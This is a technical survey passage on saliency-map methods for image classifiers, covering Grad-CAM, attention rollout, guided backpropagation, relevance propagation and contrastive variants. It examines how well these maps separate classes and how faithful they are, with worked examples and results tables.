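Grad-CAM's final ReLU affects unlikely classes most. ResNet averages each channel over the whole grid just before its last layer, and Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) note in *There and Back Again* that the gradient in such networks is the same in every cell. The weighted sum inside the ReLU therefore divides the logit exactly among the cells, apart from a constant. If the earlier table of contributions gives these sums for the three-patch photograph, the ReLU changes the row for car from −1, −1, 1 to 0, 0, 1. The map then shows that the grass supports "car" but not that the head and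 body count against it, which a signed map would show. The rows for dog and cat have no negative entries, so the ReLU does not change them. If every cell counted against a class, its Grad-CAM map would be blank.

### Attention maps have no class in them

Transformers come with numbers that look like a ready-made explanation. In each layer, *attention weights* determine how much each patch of the image draws on every other patch. *Attention rollout* combines them over the layers. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, give the formula as

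$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

where $A_L$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer $L$, averaged over the parallel attention heads, and the identity matrix $I$ accounts for the information that bypasses attention. The map is the row that belongs to the *classification token*, an extra item from which the last layer computes the logits.

This formula does not contain $c$. The network computes its attention weights before it computes any logit, so the attention map for an unpredicted class is identical to the map for the predicted class. This is why the attention-based maps in the breast MRI study did not differ between benign and malignant. Attention maps can still show where information flowed.

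On the transformer ViT-B/16, Nishankar and colleagues found rollout to be the most stable of 13 methods under small changes to the image. But its highest point fell inside a box around the object in only 64% of images, compared with about 61% for a random pixel. They explained only predicted classes, so ignoring the class could not lower rollout's scores.

Grad-CAM can be used on transformers, but the choice of layer matters. The last layer of ViT-B/16 uses only the classification token, so the gradient on the final patches is zero for every class. Nishankar and colleagues therefore computed the map one block earlier.

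### Why two classes can get the same map

The most innocent reason is shared evidence, as with the body in the three-patch photograph or the two similar bird species discussed earlier.

Some backward rules, however, lose the class along the way. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed how this happens in guided backpropagation. They analysed a small network with random weights, in which a set of filters $w^{(i)}$ scans the patches $y^{(j)}$ of an image and a final layer gives each filter response a weight $V_{ij,c}$ for each class. Up to scale, the map for class $c$ is

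$$s_c(x) \propto \sum_j D_j^T \sum_{i:\; w^{(i)T}y^{(j)}>0} h(V_{ij,c})\, w^{(i)}$$

where $D_j^T$ puts patch $j$ back in its place in the image. For a plain gradient, $h$ leaves the class weight as it is. For guided backpropagation, it turns negative weights into zero.

The inner sum includes only filters that responded to the patch, all of which resemble it to some extent. If the weights are never negative, adding up many such filters averages out their differences and reproduces the patch. Switching from dog to cat changes the individual weights but hardly changes the sum. With plain gradients, positive and negative weights are equally common, so the resemblance cancels and leaves noise that depends on the class. Nie and colleagues proved that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately recovers the input image for every class. About a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in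 three colours are enough for an error below 0.1.

That proof is for random weights, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't apply directly to trained networks. But they saw the same behaviour in a trained VGG-16 given a photograph of a tabby cat. When they switched to randomly chosen logits, the maps from guided backpropagation and DeconvNet hardly changed, while the gradient map changed a lot.

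Layer-wise relevance propagation loses the class in another way. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied a popular variant that passes only positive contributions backwards. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. They proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank one, $C = a\gamma^T$. Multiplying any starting vector $v$ by it gives

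$$Cv = a\,(\gamma^T v) = \lambda a$$

so the starting vector, which carries the class, determines only the number $\lambda$. Rescaling the map for display removes $\lambda$ too.

A two-unit example shows how quickly the maps for two classes can converge. Suppose each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to that unit's neighbour. Starting from (1, 0) for dog and (0, 1) for cat, one layer gives (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After five layers, the maps are almost identical, at (0.5002, 0.4998) and (0.4998, 0.5002). If the shares were 150% and −50% instead, the difference would double at every layer. Negative values preserve the difference between classes, but they can also amplify noise. Sixt and colleagues found that relevance propagation with heavily weighted negative contributions did not converge, but its maps were rather noisy.

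The experiments used 200 images with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a smaller network. For one photograph, positive-only relevance propagation on VGG-16 produced maps for the "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" logits that looked identical. After scaling, the L1 norm of their difference (the sum of the absolute differences) was 0.000371. The same insensitivity to class probably explains why the zebra and the elephant had the same map.

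Sixt and colleagues also replaced the last layer's weights with random numbers. This changes every logit, so a faithful map should change too, but the maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same. Of the modified backward rules they tested, only DeepLIFT passed. DeepLIFT compares the network's response to the image with its response to a reference image, and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other during the backward pass. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the rest. The theory predicted this failure, which strongly supports the explanation.

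Grad-CAM has neither problem at the last convolutional layer, but people sometimes apply it to earlier layers for a sharper picture. This works badly because, as Rebuffi and colleagues explain, Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the grid, so every cell gets the same channel weights. If the channels of an early layer respond to dogs and cats alike, no choice of weights can separate the dog from the cat. They found that classes are easier to tell apart from the activations of deeper layers. On ResNet-50, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map landed on the right object about 90% of the time at the best layer. Most earlier layers did worse than always pointing at the centre of the image, which succeeds 69.6% of the time.

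### The most likely class against the least likely

Rebuffi and colleagues measured class sensitivity on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. For each photograph, they computed one map for the class with the highest score and one for the class with the lowest, then correlated the two. On VGG-16, the correlation was close to 1 for guided backpropagation and for excitation backpropagation, another method that passes back only positive contributions. It was negative for Grad-CAM and for gradients summed over the channels.

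Li and colleagues repeated the test for seven methods, using two networks and two photo datasets. The table gives their averages and the insertion scores from the same study.

| Method | Correlation between highest and lowest class | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | 0.384 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.516 | 0.286 |
| Gradient | 0.461 | 0.282 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.226 | 0.397 |
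| Grad-CAM | 0.013 | 0.430 |
| Occlusion | −0.099 | 0.308 |
| RISE | −0.239 | 0.434 |

Guided backpropagation got a higher insertion score than gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, even though its maps were practically the same for the two classes. An insertion test tracks one class at a time, so it doesn't show whether a method produces the same map for another class. Someone who chooses a method by insertion score alone could easily pick one that is useless for unpredicted classes.

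The result for plain gradients is less clear. Nie and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Mahendran and Vedaldi as showing that gradient maps are very sensitive to the class, while Rebuffi and colleagues cite the same paper as showing that they are not. A correlation of 0.461 falls between these two claims. Some of the disagreement may come from how people display gradients. If a pixel raises one class's logit and lowers another's by the same amount, a map of absolute values marks it identically for both classes.

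It is also unclear what the correlation should be. Rebuffi and colleagues want it close to zero because they assume the lowest-scoring class is not in the picture, so its map should be uninformative. But a class can also score low because the network found evidence against it. In the three-patch photograph, the exact maps for dog (3, 2, 0) and car (−1, −1, 1) have a correlation of −0.94, and both are correct. Li and colleagues accept values at or below zero, which seems more sensible. They also warn that a low correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a good method. Noise drawn separately for each class would also have a correlation close to zero.

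Rebuffi and colleagues proposed a remedy, *meta-saliency*, which takes one small training step to make the network more likely to predict the explained class before computing the map. This moved the correlation closer to zero for nearly every method, partly by making the map for the lowest-scoring class look more random. They expected and wanted this because that class was absent. But aiming for zero is harmful when someone wants to know why the class scored so low, because it removes the information they need. The map also describes a slightly different network from the original.

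### The two leading classes

Comparing the most and least likely of 1,000 classes is an easy test. In one of Rebuffi and colleagues' examples, the two classes were a corgi and a black widow spider. People more often want to compare the predicted class with its closest rival, and Williamson, Dwyer and Ji (2025), in *CASE*, designed a test for this. They sampled 1,000 validation images for each network and kept those that it classified correctly, so the second class was always a wrong one. For each image, they computed the maps $E$ and $E'$ for the two highest-scoring classes, took the top 5% of pixels in each, and measured the overlap:

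$$F = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(E)\cap \text{top}_k(E')\,|}{k}$$

where $k$ is the number of pixels in the top 5%.

Williamson and colleagues then tested whether the median overlap was below 50%, using a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the images by how far their overlap is from 50% and checks whether the ranks of those below 50% add up to more than the ranks of those above. A small p-value is evidence that the median overlap is under half, while a p-value near 1 means that the overlaps tend to be over half. The 50% threshold is lenient, as they acknowledge, because two random selections of 5% of the pixels would share only about 5% of the selected pixels.

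The CASE paper compares Grad-CAM, four Grad-CAM variants and the paper's own CASE method on four networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives the p-values.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
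| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Grad-CAM failed the test on ResNet, VGG and ConvNeXt. On the first two, its maps for the leading classes mostly shared more than half of their top pixels. On ConvNeXt, the failure means only that the test could not show that the overlap was below half. These results don't contradict the near-zero correlation that Li and colleagues found for Grad-CAM, because they compared the highest-scoring class with the lowest. Grad-CAM's maps can differ for dissimilar classes, such as a corgi and a spider, and still be almost the same for two similar birds.

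The p-values don't measure how large the overlap was. With hundreds of images, a median overlap of 48% could produce a tiny p-value. The test also depends on very little of the map. On a 7-by-7 grid, the top 5% of the area is about two and a half cells, so for ResNet the test mostly checks whether the two maps peak in the same place. The overlap rises when more of the map is selected, as Williamson and colleagues found when they also tried 10% and 15% in a 2026 revision.

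Williamson and colleagues retrained DenseNet five times on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, and every method passed each time. They attribute this to the network's design, but their follow-up suggests that the choice of layer mattered more. The successful maps came from the final convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class, compared with several hundred in the other networks. When the researchers instead used the normalisation layer just before the classifier, only CASE and Score-CAM passed.

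It isn't obvious which DenseNet maps are better. The normalisation layer gathers the output of many earlier layers, while the final convolutional layer supplies only some of what the classifier receives. Maps from the convolutional layer differ more between classes, but they may also leave out evidence that the classes share. Williamson and colleagues conclude that selective layers may give more faithful explanations, but their overlap results alone can't establish this.

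### Removing what rival classes share

CASE, the method, modifies Grad-CAM so that the map leaves out whatever the explained class shares with its rivals. For an explained class $u$, it finds the classes that the network most often confuses with $u$ on a separate set of images. The main experiments use three. With $g_u$ for the gradient of the logit $S_u$ with respect to the activations $A$, it takes the mean $m$ of the gradients of those rival classes $\mathcal{V}$ and removes from $g_u$ the part that points in the same direction:

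$$m = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}} g_v, \qquad t = \frac{g_u\cdot m}{m\cdot m+\epsilon}, \qquad g_u^{\perp} = g_u - t\,m$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The map is $\text{ReLU}(g_u^{\perp}\cdot A)$, enlarged to the size of the image.

CASE was the only method to pass the overlap test on all four networks, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. The second-highest class on an image will often be one that the network tends to confuse with the first. In those cases, CASE removes part of that class's gradient before the test compares the two maps, so low overlap is almost guaranteed.

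The projection can also give a wrong answer. If each patch in the photograph is one feature with an activation of 1, the gradients equal the contributions in the table. With dog and cat as each other's only rival, the projection turns the dog gradient (3, 2, 0) into (1.6, −0.8, 0), and the ReLU leaves only the head. This is correct, since the head separates dog from cat. The projection turns the cat gradient (1, 2, 0) into (−0.6, 0.9, 0), so the CASE map for cat marks only the body and does not overlap with the map for dog. The cat map is misleading because the body adds 2 to both logits and is no more evidence for cat than for dog. Subtracting the dog row from the cat row would give (−2, 0, 0), which correctly shows that nothing in the photograph favours cat. The projection goes wrong because it rescales the dog gradient by 7/13 before subtracting it, so some of the shared evidence remains.

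To check faithfulness, Williamson and colleagues hid the top-ranked pixels for the predicted class and recorded how far that class's probability fell. A larger drop counts as more faithful.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.192 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.187 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.102 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.170 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.135 |
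| LayerCAM | 0.169 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.154 |
| Score-CAM | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.147 |
| CASE | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.132 |

On DenseNet and ResNet, no method differed significantly from CASE. On ConvNeXt, CASE did significantly better than Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM. For VGG, the paper's text is inconsistent with its numbers. According to the text, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Score-CAM all produced significantly larger drops than CASE, but the drop for Grad-CAM++ was smaller (0.102 against 0.132). A later passage lists only Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM as significantly different from CASE, although the p-value for Score-CAM is 0.006. Going by the numbers, CASE did better than Grad-CAM++ on VGG and worse than LayerCAM and Score-CAM.

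A standard correction for these 20 comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0025. Only CASE's win over Grad-CAM++ and its loss to LayerCAM, both on VGG, meet that threshold. So CASE seems about as good as its competitors on this measure, which is roughly what Williamson and colleagues claim. They suggest that evidence shared between classes may affect the probability more than distinctive evidence does, in which case a map of distinctive evidence will tend to produce modest drops.

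The drops were measured only for the predicted class. Nobody checked whether hiding the pixels that CASE ranked highest for the second class lowers that class's logit, so the faithfulness of its maps for unpredicted classes is untested. Williamson and colleagues also limit their claims to convolutional networks and did not compare CASE with other contrastive methods.

### When overlap is a sign of failure

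The two leading classes often share most of their evidence, so the overlap test can be wrong to count a high overlap as a fault. Williamson and colleagues illustrate pairs such as green lizard and American chameleon, and valley and cliff. A network could well recognise both lizards by the same body and separate them by small differences in the weights. Faithful logit maps for the two classes would then overlap almost completely.

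Overlap also depends on the cut-off, even when the maps and the classifier stay the same. If a tester takes only the top patch of each exact map in the three-patch photograph, the patch is the head for dog and the body for cat, so the overlap is zero. If the tester takes the top two patches, they are the head and the body for both classes, so the overlap is 100%.

Low overlap does not prove success either. Score-CAM passed the test on ResNet, yet Williamson and colleagues describe its maps in their ResNet examples as often "visually identical or absent". A blank map has no real top 5%, so its overlap with another map may depend on how the software breaks ties.

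Some methods can be shown to be insensitive to the class without assuming which pixels each class uses. Attention rollout has no class in its formula, and guided backpropagation gives the same map after the last layer is scrambled. Methods like Grad-CAM do use the class, so overlap between two classes' maps has to be checked against the network by hiding the shared pixels and recording both logits. In the photograph, hiding the body lowers the dog and cat logits by 2 each, so the body belongs in both maps. If hiding the shared pixels lowered only the dog logit, the cat map would be wrong, even if it looked plausible.

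## How can a map show why one class scored above another?

The most direct way is to subtract one class's map from the other's. In the three-patch photograph, this showed that the head was the only reason cat lost to dog. Subtraction also works in a real network for any method that is linear in the output it explains, such as a plain gradient or Grad-CAM without its final ReLU. For these methods, the difference between the two maps equals the map for $S_{\text{cat}} - S_{\text{dog}}$, which takes a single backward pass to compute.

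But a contrastive map requires someone to name the rival class, and people often just want to know why the photograph is not a cat. So the main question in making these maps is what to subtract.

### Weighting the rivals

A two-class network can have two logits and a softmax, or one output that a *sigmoid* function turns into the probability of the first class. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, show that the two designs are equivalent for a linear classifier when the single output's weights equal the difference between the two logits' weights. Explaining the single output therefore means explaining $S_1 - S_2$, which is already a contrast between the classes. Explaining $S_1$ alone gives a different answer, even though the classifier is effectively the same.

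There were already two ways of extending this to more classes. *Mean contrast* subtracts the average map of all the other classes, and *max contrast* subtracts only the map of the highest-scoring other class. Wang and Wang instead weight each rival by its share of the remaining probability. With $\phi^t$ for the logit map of the explained class $t$, their *weighted contrast* is

$$\phi^t_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\,\phi^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{P_s}{1-P_t}$$

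These weights follow from the softmax. Differentiating the probability of class $t$ gives

$$\nabla P_t = P_t\Bigl(\nabla S_t - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k\Bigr)$$

The sum includes $t$ itself. Moving that term out of the sum leaves $(1-P_t)\nabla S_t$, and dividing everything in the bracket by $1-P_t$ gives

$$\nabla P_t = P_t(1-P_t)\Bigl(\nabla S_t - \sum_{s\neq t}\frac{P_s}{1-P_t}\nabla S_s\Bigr)$$

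The bracket is the weighted contrast of the gradients, and the factor in front is one number for the whole map. Starting the backward pass at the probability instead of the logit therefore gives the weighted contrast up to scale, without computing a map for every class. This also works for Grad-CAM without the final ReLU, which would erase the contrast's negative values. With integrated gradients, however, the weights $\alpha_s$ change along the path from the blank image to the real one, so explaining the probability is not the same as subtracting the logit maps with one fixed set of weights.

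The bracket is also the gradient of the log-odds of class $t$. When a class has a tiny probability, $P_t(1-P_t)$ is close to zero, so the gradient of the probability almost vanishes. The gradient of the log-odds gives the same map without this shrinkage, which makes it useful for classes the classifier did not predict.

*Grad-CAM++* (2017) had already derived the formula for the activations of a convolutional layer, and *ECSEL* (2026) derives a version for proportional changes in each feature. *ECSEL* also explains in words that a feature raises the probability of a class only if it raises that class's logit by more than the probability-weighted average over all the classes.

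In the three-patch photograph, dog has 99.75% of the probability not assigned to cat, and car has the other 0.25%. The head's weighted contrast for cat is therefore $1 - (0.9975 \times 3 - 0.0025 \times 1) \approx -1.99$. The four kinds of map for cat are as follows.

| What is subtracted from the cat map | Head | Body | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of dog and car (mean contrast) | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
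| Dog (max contrast) | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog and car, by probability (weighted contrast) | −1.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Mean contrast is poor at showing why cat scored above dog because it gives car as much weight as dog. The animal's body still looks like evidence for cat, although it supports dog just as much. With hundreds of classes, the average of the other maps is usually small, so subtracting it hardly changes the original map. Wang and Wang saw this with 200 bird species, and Eriksson and colleagues replicated the result.

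Max and weighted contrast give nearly the same result here because dog is the only other likely class. They differ when a third class is also likely. In one of Wang and Wang's bird photographs, the head supported both the top-ranked species, the groove-billed ani, and the third-ranked one, the shiny cowbird, but the weighted maps showed that it supported the cowbird more than the ani. Max contrast did not show this because it compares the two leading classes only with each other, so their maps are exact negatives.

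The gradient of the cat probability is about −0.21 for the head, but removing the head entirely raises that probability by 0.35. The gradient gives the correct direction of the change but not its size, because a gradient describes only small changes.

### A test that the method was bound to win

In the first of two kinds of experiment, Wang and Wang changed every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, in the direction given by the sign of its score in a gradient map, and measured the change in the logit, the probability and the network's accuracy. They tested nine networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy most. A larger rise in the logit did not reliably come with a rise in either.

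The second experiment used networks fine-tuned on collections of similar classes: birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. Wang and Wang chose photographs whose second-ranked class had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the pixels that a map marked as supporting a class, or only those it marked as opposing the class, and blurred or blanked the rest. They scored the result by each leading class's share of the two classes' combined probability, which is $e^{S_1}/(e^{S_1}+e^{S_2})$ for the first class and one minus that for the second.

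Weighted maps did better on all five collections. In one photograph, the network gave northern fulmar a probability of 0.731 and black-footed albatross 0.221. When the researchers blurred the pixels that counted against albatross in the weighted map, the albatross probability rose to 0.835, but it fell below 0.05 when they used the ordinary Grad-CAM map instead.

Eriksson and colleagues repeated the bird experiment with their own code. Unlike in the original experiment, they changed the same number of pixels for both kinds of map, so neither could gain from marking a larger area. The table gives the relative probabilities for Grad-CAM with blurring.

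| Study and class | Full image | Supporting pixels kept, logit map | Supporting pixels kept, weighted map | Opposing pixels kept, logit map | Opposing pixels kept, weighted map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first class | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.440 | 0.248 |
| Original, second class | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Reproduction, first class | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
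| Reproduction, second class | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

Keeping only the pixels that supposedly oppose the second class, which the network did not predict, should lower that class's relative probability. With the logit map, the probability rose instead in both studies.

The numbers therefore reproduce well, but the paper's description of the method was less reliable. It gave the wrong limit for the pixel changes (0.001, when the researchers had used 0.003) and a wrong equation for enforcing it. The reproduced heat maps also looked different, with much larger negative areas than the originals, probably because Wang and Wang had not described how they drew theirs.

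Eriksson and colleagues also object that every result uses the probability as the score, so a method that starts from the probability will obviously beat the same method started from the logit. For the first experiment, this is close to a mathematical fact. If every pixel may change by at most a tiny $\epsilon$, following the signs of an output's gradient gives the largest possible first-order rise in that output. Whether the score is the probability or the logit, its own gradient must therefore raise it most. In the reproduction, the logit maps did raise the logit.

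The blurring experiment is less circular, because blurring is a large change and Grad-CAM maps are coarse. But the relative probability depends only on the gap between the two leading logits, and when two classes lead, the weighted map is mostly a map of that gap. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that weighted maps show what separates two close classes, but not that logit maps are wrong about the logit.

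The method also makes little difference when the network is confident. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the blurring on photographs whose second class had a probability below 0.1. When they kept the supporting pixels, the first class's relative probability was 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the weighted map. They left out the second class, whose relative probability averaged only 0.01, so the maps for unpredicted classes remain untested on confidently classified photographs.

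The formula suggests that when one class has nearly all the probability, its weight $\alpha$ is close to 1 for every other explained class, so the weighted map for each losing class is its own logit map minus the winner's. Eriksson and colleagues found that gradients grow with the logit, and they expect a dominant class's map to be about three to four times as strong as the others. The weighted maps for most losing classes should therefore resemble the winner's map with the colours reversed. For a photograph of a dog, such a map is a fair answer to why the classifier did not choose "teapot", but it contains almost no information about teapots.

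On vision transformers, both weighted and ordinary Grad-CAM mostly produced nonsense. A form of attention rollout that weights the attention by its gradients worked better. For a plate that the network could classify as either pad thai or a rice dish, this method marked the noodles for pad thai and the rice for the rice dish.

### Relevance propagation and its contrastive form

When layer-wise relevance propagation passes the logit of the explained class down from one layer to the next, the most common rule gives unit $i$ a relevance of

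$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^{+}}\,R_j$$

where $x_i$ is the unit's activation, $w_{ij}^{+}$ is its weight into unit $j$ of the layer above, with negative weights set to zero, and $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$. Each unit above passes its relevance down in proportion to what the units below contributed to it. The fractions add up to 1, so no relevance gets lost, and the scores of all the pixels add up to the logit.

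In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp found on three networks that the maps for the three top-ranked classes looked alike, and even resembled a map for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. They attributed this to the pattern of active units, which is the same whichever class the backward pass starts from. The convergence proof by Sixt and colleagues explains the similarity more fully because it covers the values as well as the pattern.

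Their remedy, *contrastive layer-wise relevance propagation* (CLRP), runs a second backward pass for an opposite concept, such as "not zebra", and keeps what is left after subtraction:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

The opposite concept has two versions. CLRP1 divides the zebra's logit equally among all the other classes and propagates it from there. CLRP2 reverses the sign of every weight leading into the zebra logit. Because the rule follows only positive weights, the second pass then starts from the units that had lowered the zebra logit. Both passes distribute the same total, so the maps can be subtracted without rescaling.

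Both versions separated the zebra from the elephant, even in photographs of mixed herds. Gu and colleagues report that the maps always differed between classes but did not always make sense to a person.

However, subtracting one map from another can't restore what the backward pass has lost. In the earlier two-unit example, subtracting the cat map from the dog map after five layers leaves 0.0003 in the first unit, which is the correct one. Rescaling for display makes this difference look like a clear answer, but it would make any error of similar size look equally clear.

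Gu and colleagues ran two tests on ImageNet's validation images. The first was a stricter version of the pointing game. They kept only the strongest pixels that together made up a given share of the map's total, and counted a hit if these lay inside the box around the object. CLRP beat ordinary relevance propagation throughout. In the second, they covered a 9-by-9 patch around the map's highest point with average pixel values and measured how far the output for the correct class fell.

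| Method | Drop on AlexNet | Drop on VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| CLRP1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |

Gu and colleagues wanted to test whether a method finds pixels specific to one class, but their test can't be measuring that, because guided backpropagation scores best on VGG16 and its map barely depends on the class. The test covers only the correct class, which is usually that of the main object in the picture, so a method that finds that object will do well.

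CLRP1 is a mean contrast, so it has the weakness already described, that the class "minibus" counts as much against "bull-mastiff" as "boxer" does. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their maps for similar classes are still similar.

### A named rival

Prabhushankar and colleagues let the user choose the rival class $Q$. Their method computes the *cross-entropy loss*, which training normally minimises, as though $Q$ were the correct class, so the loss is $-\log P_Q$. The gradient of this loss shows how the network's output would have to change for $Q$ to score highest, and the method uses it in Grad-CAM in place of the gradient of a logit.

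Working the gradient out shows how closely this resembles weighted contrast:

$$-\nabla \log P_Q = -(1-P_Q)\Bigl(\nabla S_Q - \sum_{s\neq Q}\alpha_s\nabla S_s\Bigr)$$

The map for "why dog rather than cat?" is therefore the weighted contrast for cat, with the signs reversed and all values scaled by the same factor. In the three-patch photograph, it gives 1.75 for the head and almost zero for the other two patches, close to the exact difference of 2, 0 and 0.

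This explains why rivals such as golf ball and minibus gave uninformative maps for the bull-mastiff. If little in the photograph affects the rival's logit, the result is close to the map for the bull-mastiff alone. It also explains an odd case in the paper, where the rival was bull-mastiff itself and the map marked a cat that was also in the picture. When $Q$ is the predicted class, the formula marks whatever lowers that class's probability.

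The formula compares the user's chosen rival with every other class, so a third class that scores well also affects the map. If dog, wolf and cat were all likely, the map for "dog rather than cat" would partly show why wolf scored above cat. Subtracting the cat logit from the dog logit avoids this.

### A generated image of the rival

Integrated gradients and similar methods compare the photograph with a *baseline*, usually a blank image. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020) argue in *GANMEX* that a blank baseline gives poor contrasts between classes, even when one class's map is subtracted from the other's. The probability of "orange" may stay near zero along the whole path from a blank image to a photograph of an apple. The orange map is then almost empty, so subtracting it from the apple map changes little.

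This is a good objection to subtracting probabilities but a weaker one to subtracting logits. In the three-patch classifier, the cat logit rises from 0 to 3 along that path, and subtracting the logits gives exactly the right answer.

Shih and colleagues replace the blank image with the most similar realistic image that the classifier would assign to the rival class $b$:

$$B_b(x) = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}}\bigl(\lVert x-\tilde{x}\rVert - \log R(\tilde{x}) - \log P_b(\tilde{x})\bigr)$$

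Here $R(\tilde{x})$ is the probability that the image is realistic. The image comes from a *generative adversarial network*, a pair of networks in which one makes images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The classifier being explained is also used in training and supplies $P_b$.

To explain why a handwritten digit is a 0 and not a 6, the generator leaves the C-shaped stroke alone, erases the top right and closes the lower loop. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's score by the difference between the original image and the baseline, which here is the generator's version, so every unchanged pixel gets zero. This makes the maps clean, but they omit any feature the classifier uses that the generator doesn't change.

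The main test used pictures of objects pasted onto background scenes, with every pairing of object and scene as a separate class. If two classes share the scene, the map should highlight the object, and if they share the object, it should highlight the scene. The score is the average attribution on the shared area divided by the average on the area that differs, so lower is better. When the object differed, generated baselines scored 0.459 and blank ones 0.711. When the scene differed, the scores were 1.027 and 2.440. The 1.027 is a large improvement, but it means the shared object still got slightly more attribution per pixel than the scene that differed.

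Shih and colleagues also trained a generator without the classifier. Its images looked much the same, but the resulting maps hardly changed when the researchers replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, so the maps reflected what the generator had learned about a 6, not what the classifier had learned. When the generator was trained with the classifier, randomising the classifier's weights disrupted both the baselines and the maps. The method needs many images per class, and the researchers tested it mostly on small pictures with few classes.

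### Clusters of confused classes

A photograph of a cello beside a guitar has several plausible labels, and contrasting each label with all the others mixes the question of which instrument it refers to with the question of what that instrument is. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) separate these questions in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*. Their method, CWOX-2s, first sorts the classes into *confusion clusters*, groups of classes that often appear together among a network's top predictions on the training images. Screwdriver and syringe end up close together, although their meanings are unrelated.

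For the photograph of the instruments, ResNet-50's top five classes form two clusters, one with cello and violin and the other with three classes of guitar and banjo-like instruments. The first stage subtracts one cluster's map from the other's, which separates the right side of the picture from the left. The second stage contrasts the classes within a cluster and keeps only the region found in the first stage. Between cello and violin, the bottom of the body supports cello and the middle of the strings supports violin.

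To get a map for a whole cluster $C$, the method treats it as one class with the logit

$$S_C = \log\sum_{c\in C} e^{S_c}$$

The gradient of this expression is the average gradient of the classes in the cluster, weighted by their probabilities. With plain gradients, the second stage is therefore a weighted contrast that compares a class only with members of its cluster. This is a sensible fix when a third class would confuse the comparison.

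Xie and colleagues tested up to five top classes for each of 10,000 ImageNet images, so most of their maps explain classes that the network did not predict. They deleted the strongest pixels in each map and tracked

$$s = P_c\,(1-P_{C'})$$

where $c$ is the explained class and $C'$ the other classes in its cluster. A good contrastive map should make this fall quickly. With Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, the average area under the curve was 0.0075 for ordinary maps, 0.0072 for maps that contrast each class with all the others at once, and 0.0058 for the two-stage maps. Lower is better. The comparison favours the two-stage method somewhat, since $C'$ contains exactly the rivals that its second stage subtracts.

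They also showed people two heat maps and two labels and asked which belonged to which, so guessing would be right half the time. Among 60 postgraduates on a machine learning course, those who saw ordinary maps got 45% right and those who saw two-stage maps got 83% right. Among 60 first-year undergraduates, the figures were 40% and 75%. This is a large gain in plausibility, but it doesn't establish faithfulness, because a person can match a highlighted red cross to "ambulance" without learning whether the network used the cross.

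### A group of real examples

*DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a photograph with a group of real photographs. Its motivating example is a classifier that uses students' reading and writing scores to predict whether they pass a language test, and relies mostly on writing. One student fails despite writing as well as the average student who passes. A gradient-based explanation attributes the failure to writing, because the prediction is most sensitive to the writing score. But the difference between this student and those who passed is in their reading scores.

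DiffCAM averages the activations of the last convolutional layer over the image, which gives a list of features $z$. It does the same for the reference group, whose average is $\hat\mu$. It then chooses the channel weights that best separate the photograph from the group:

$$w^* = S_v^{-1}(z-\hat\mu)$$

The matrix $S_v$ measures how much the group's features vary, so a difference counts for less if the group's members often differ in the same way. The map is the sum of the channels, multiplied by these weights. For "why not cat?", the reference group is a set of cats.

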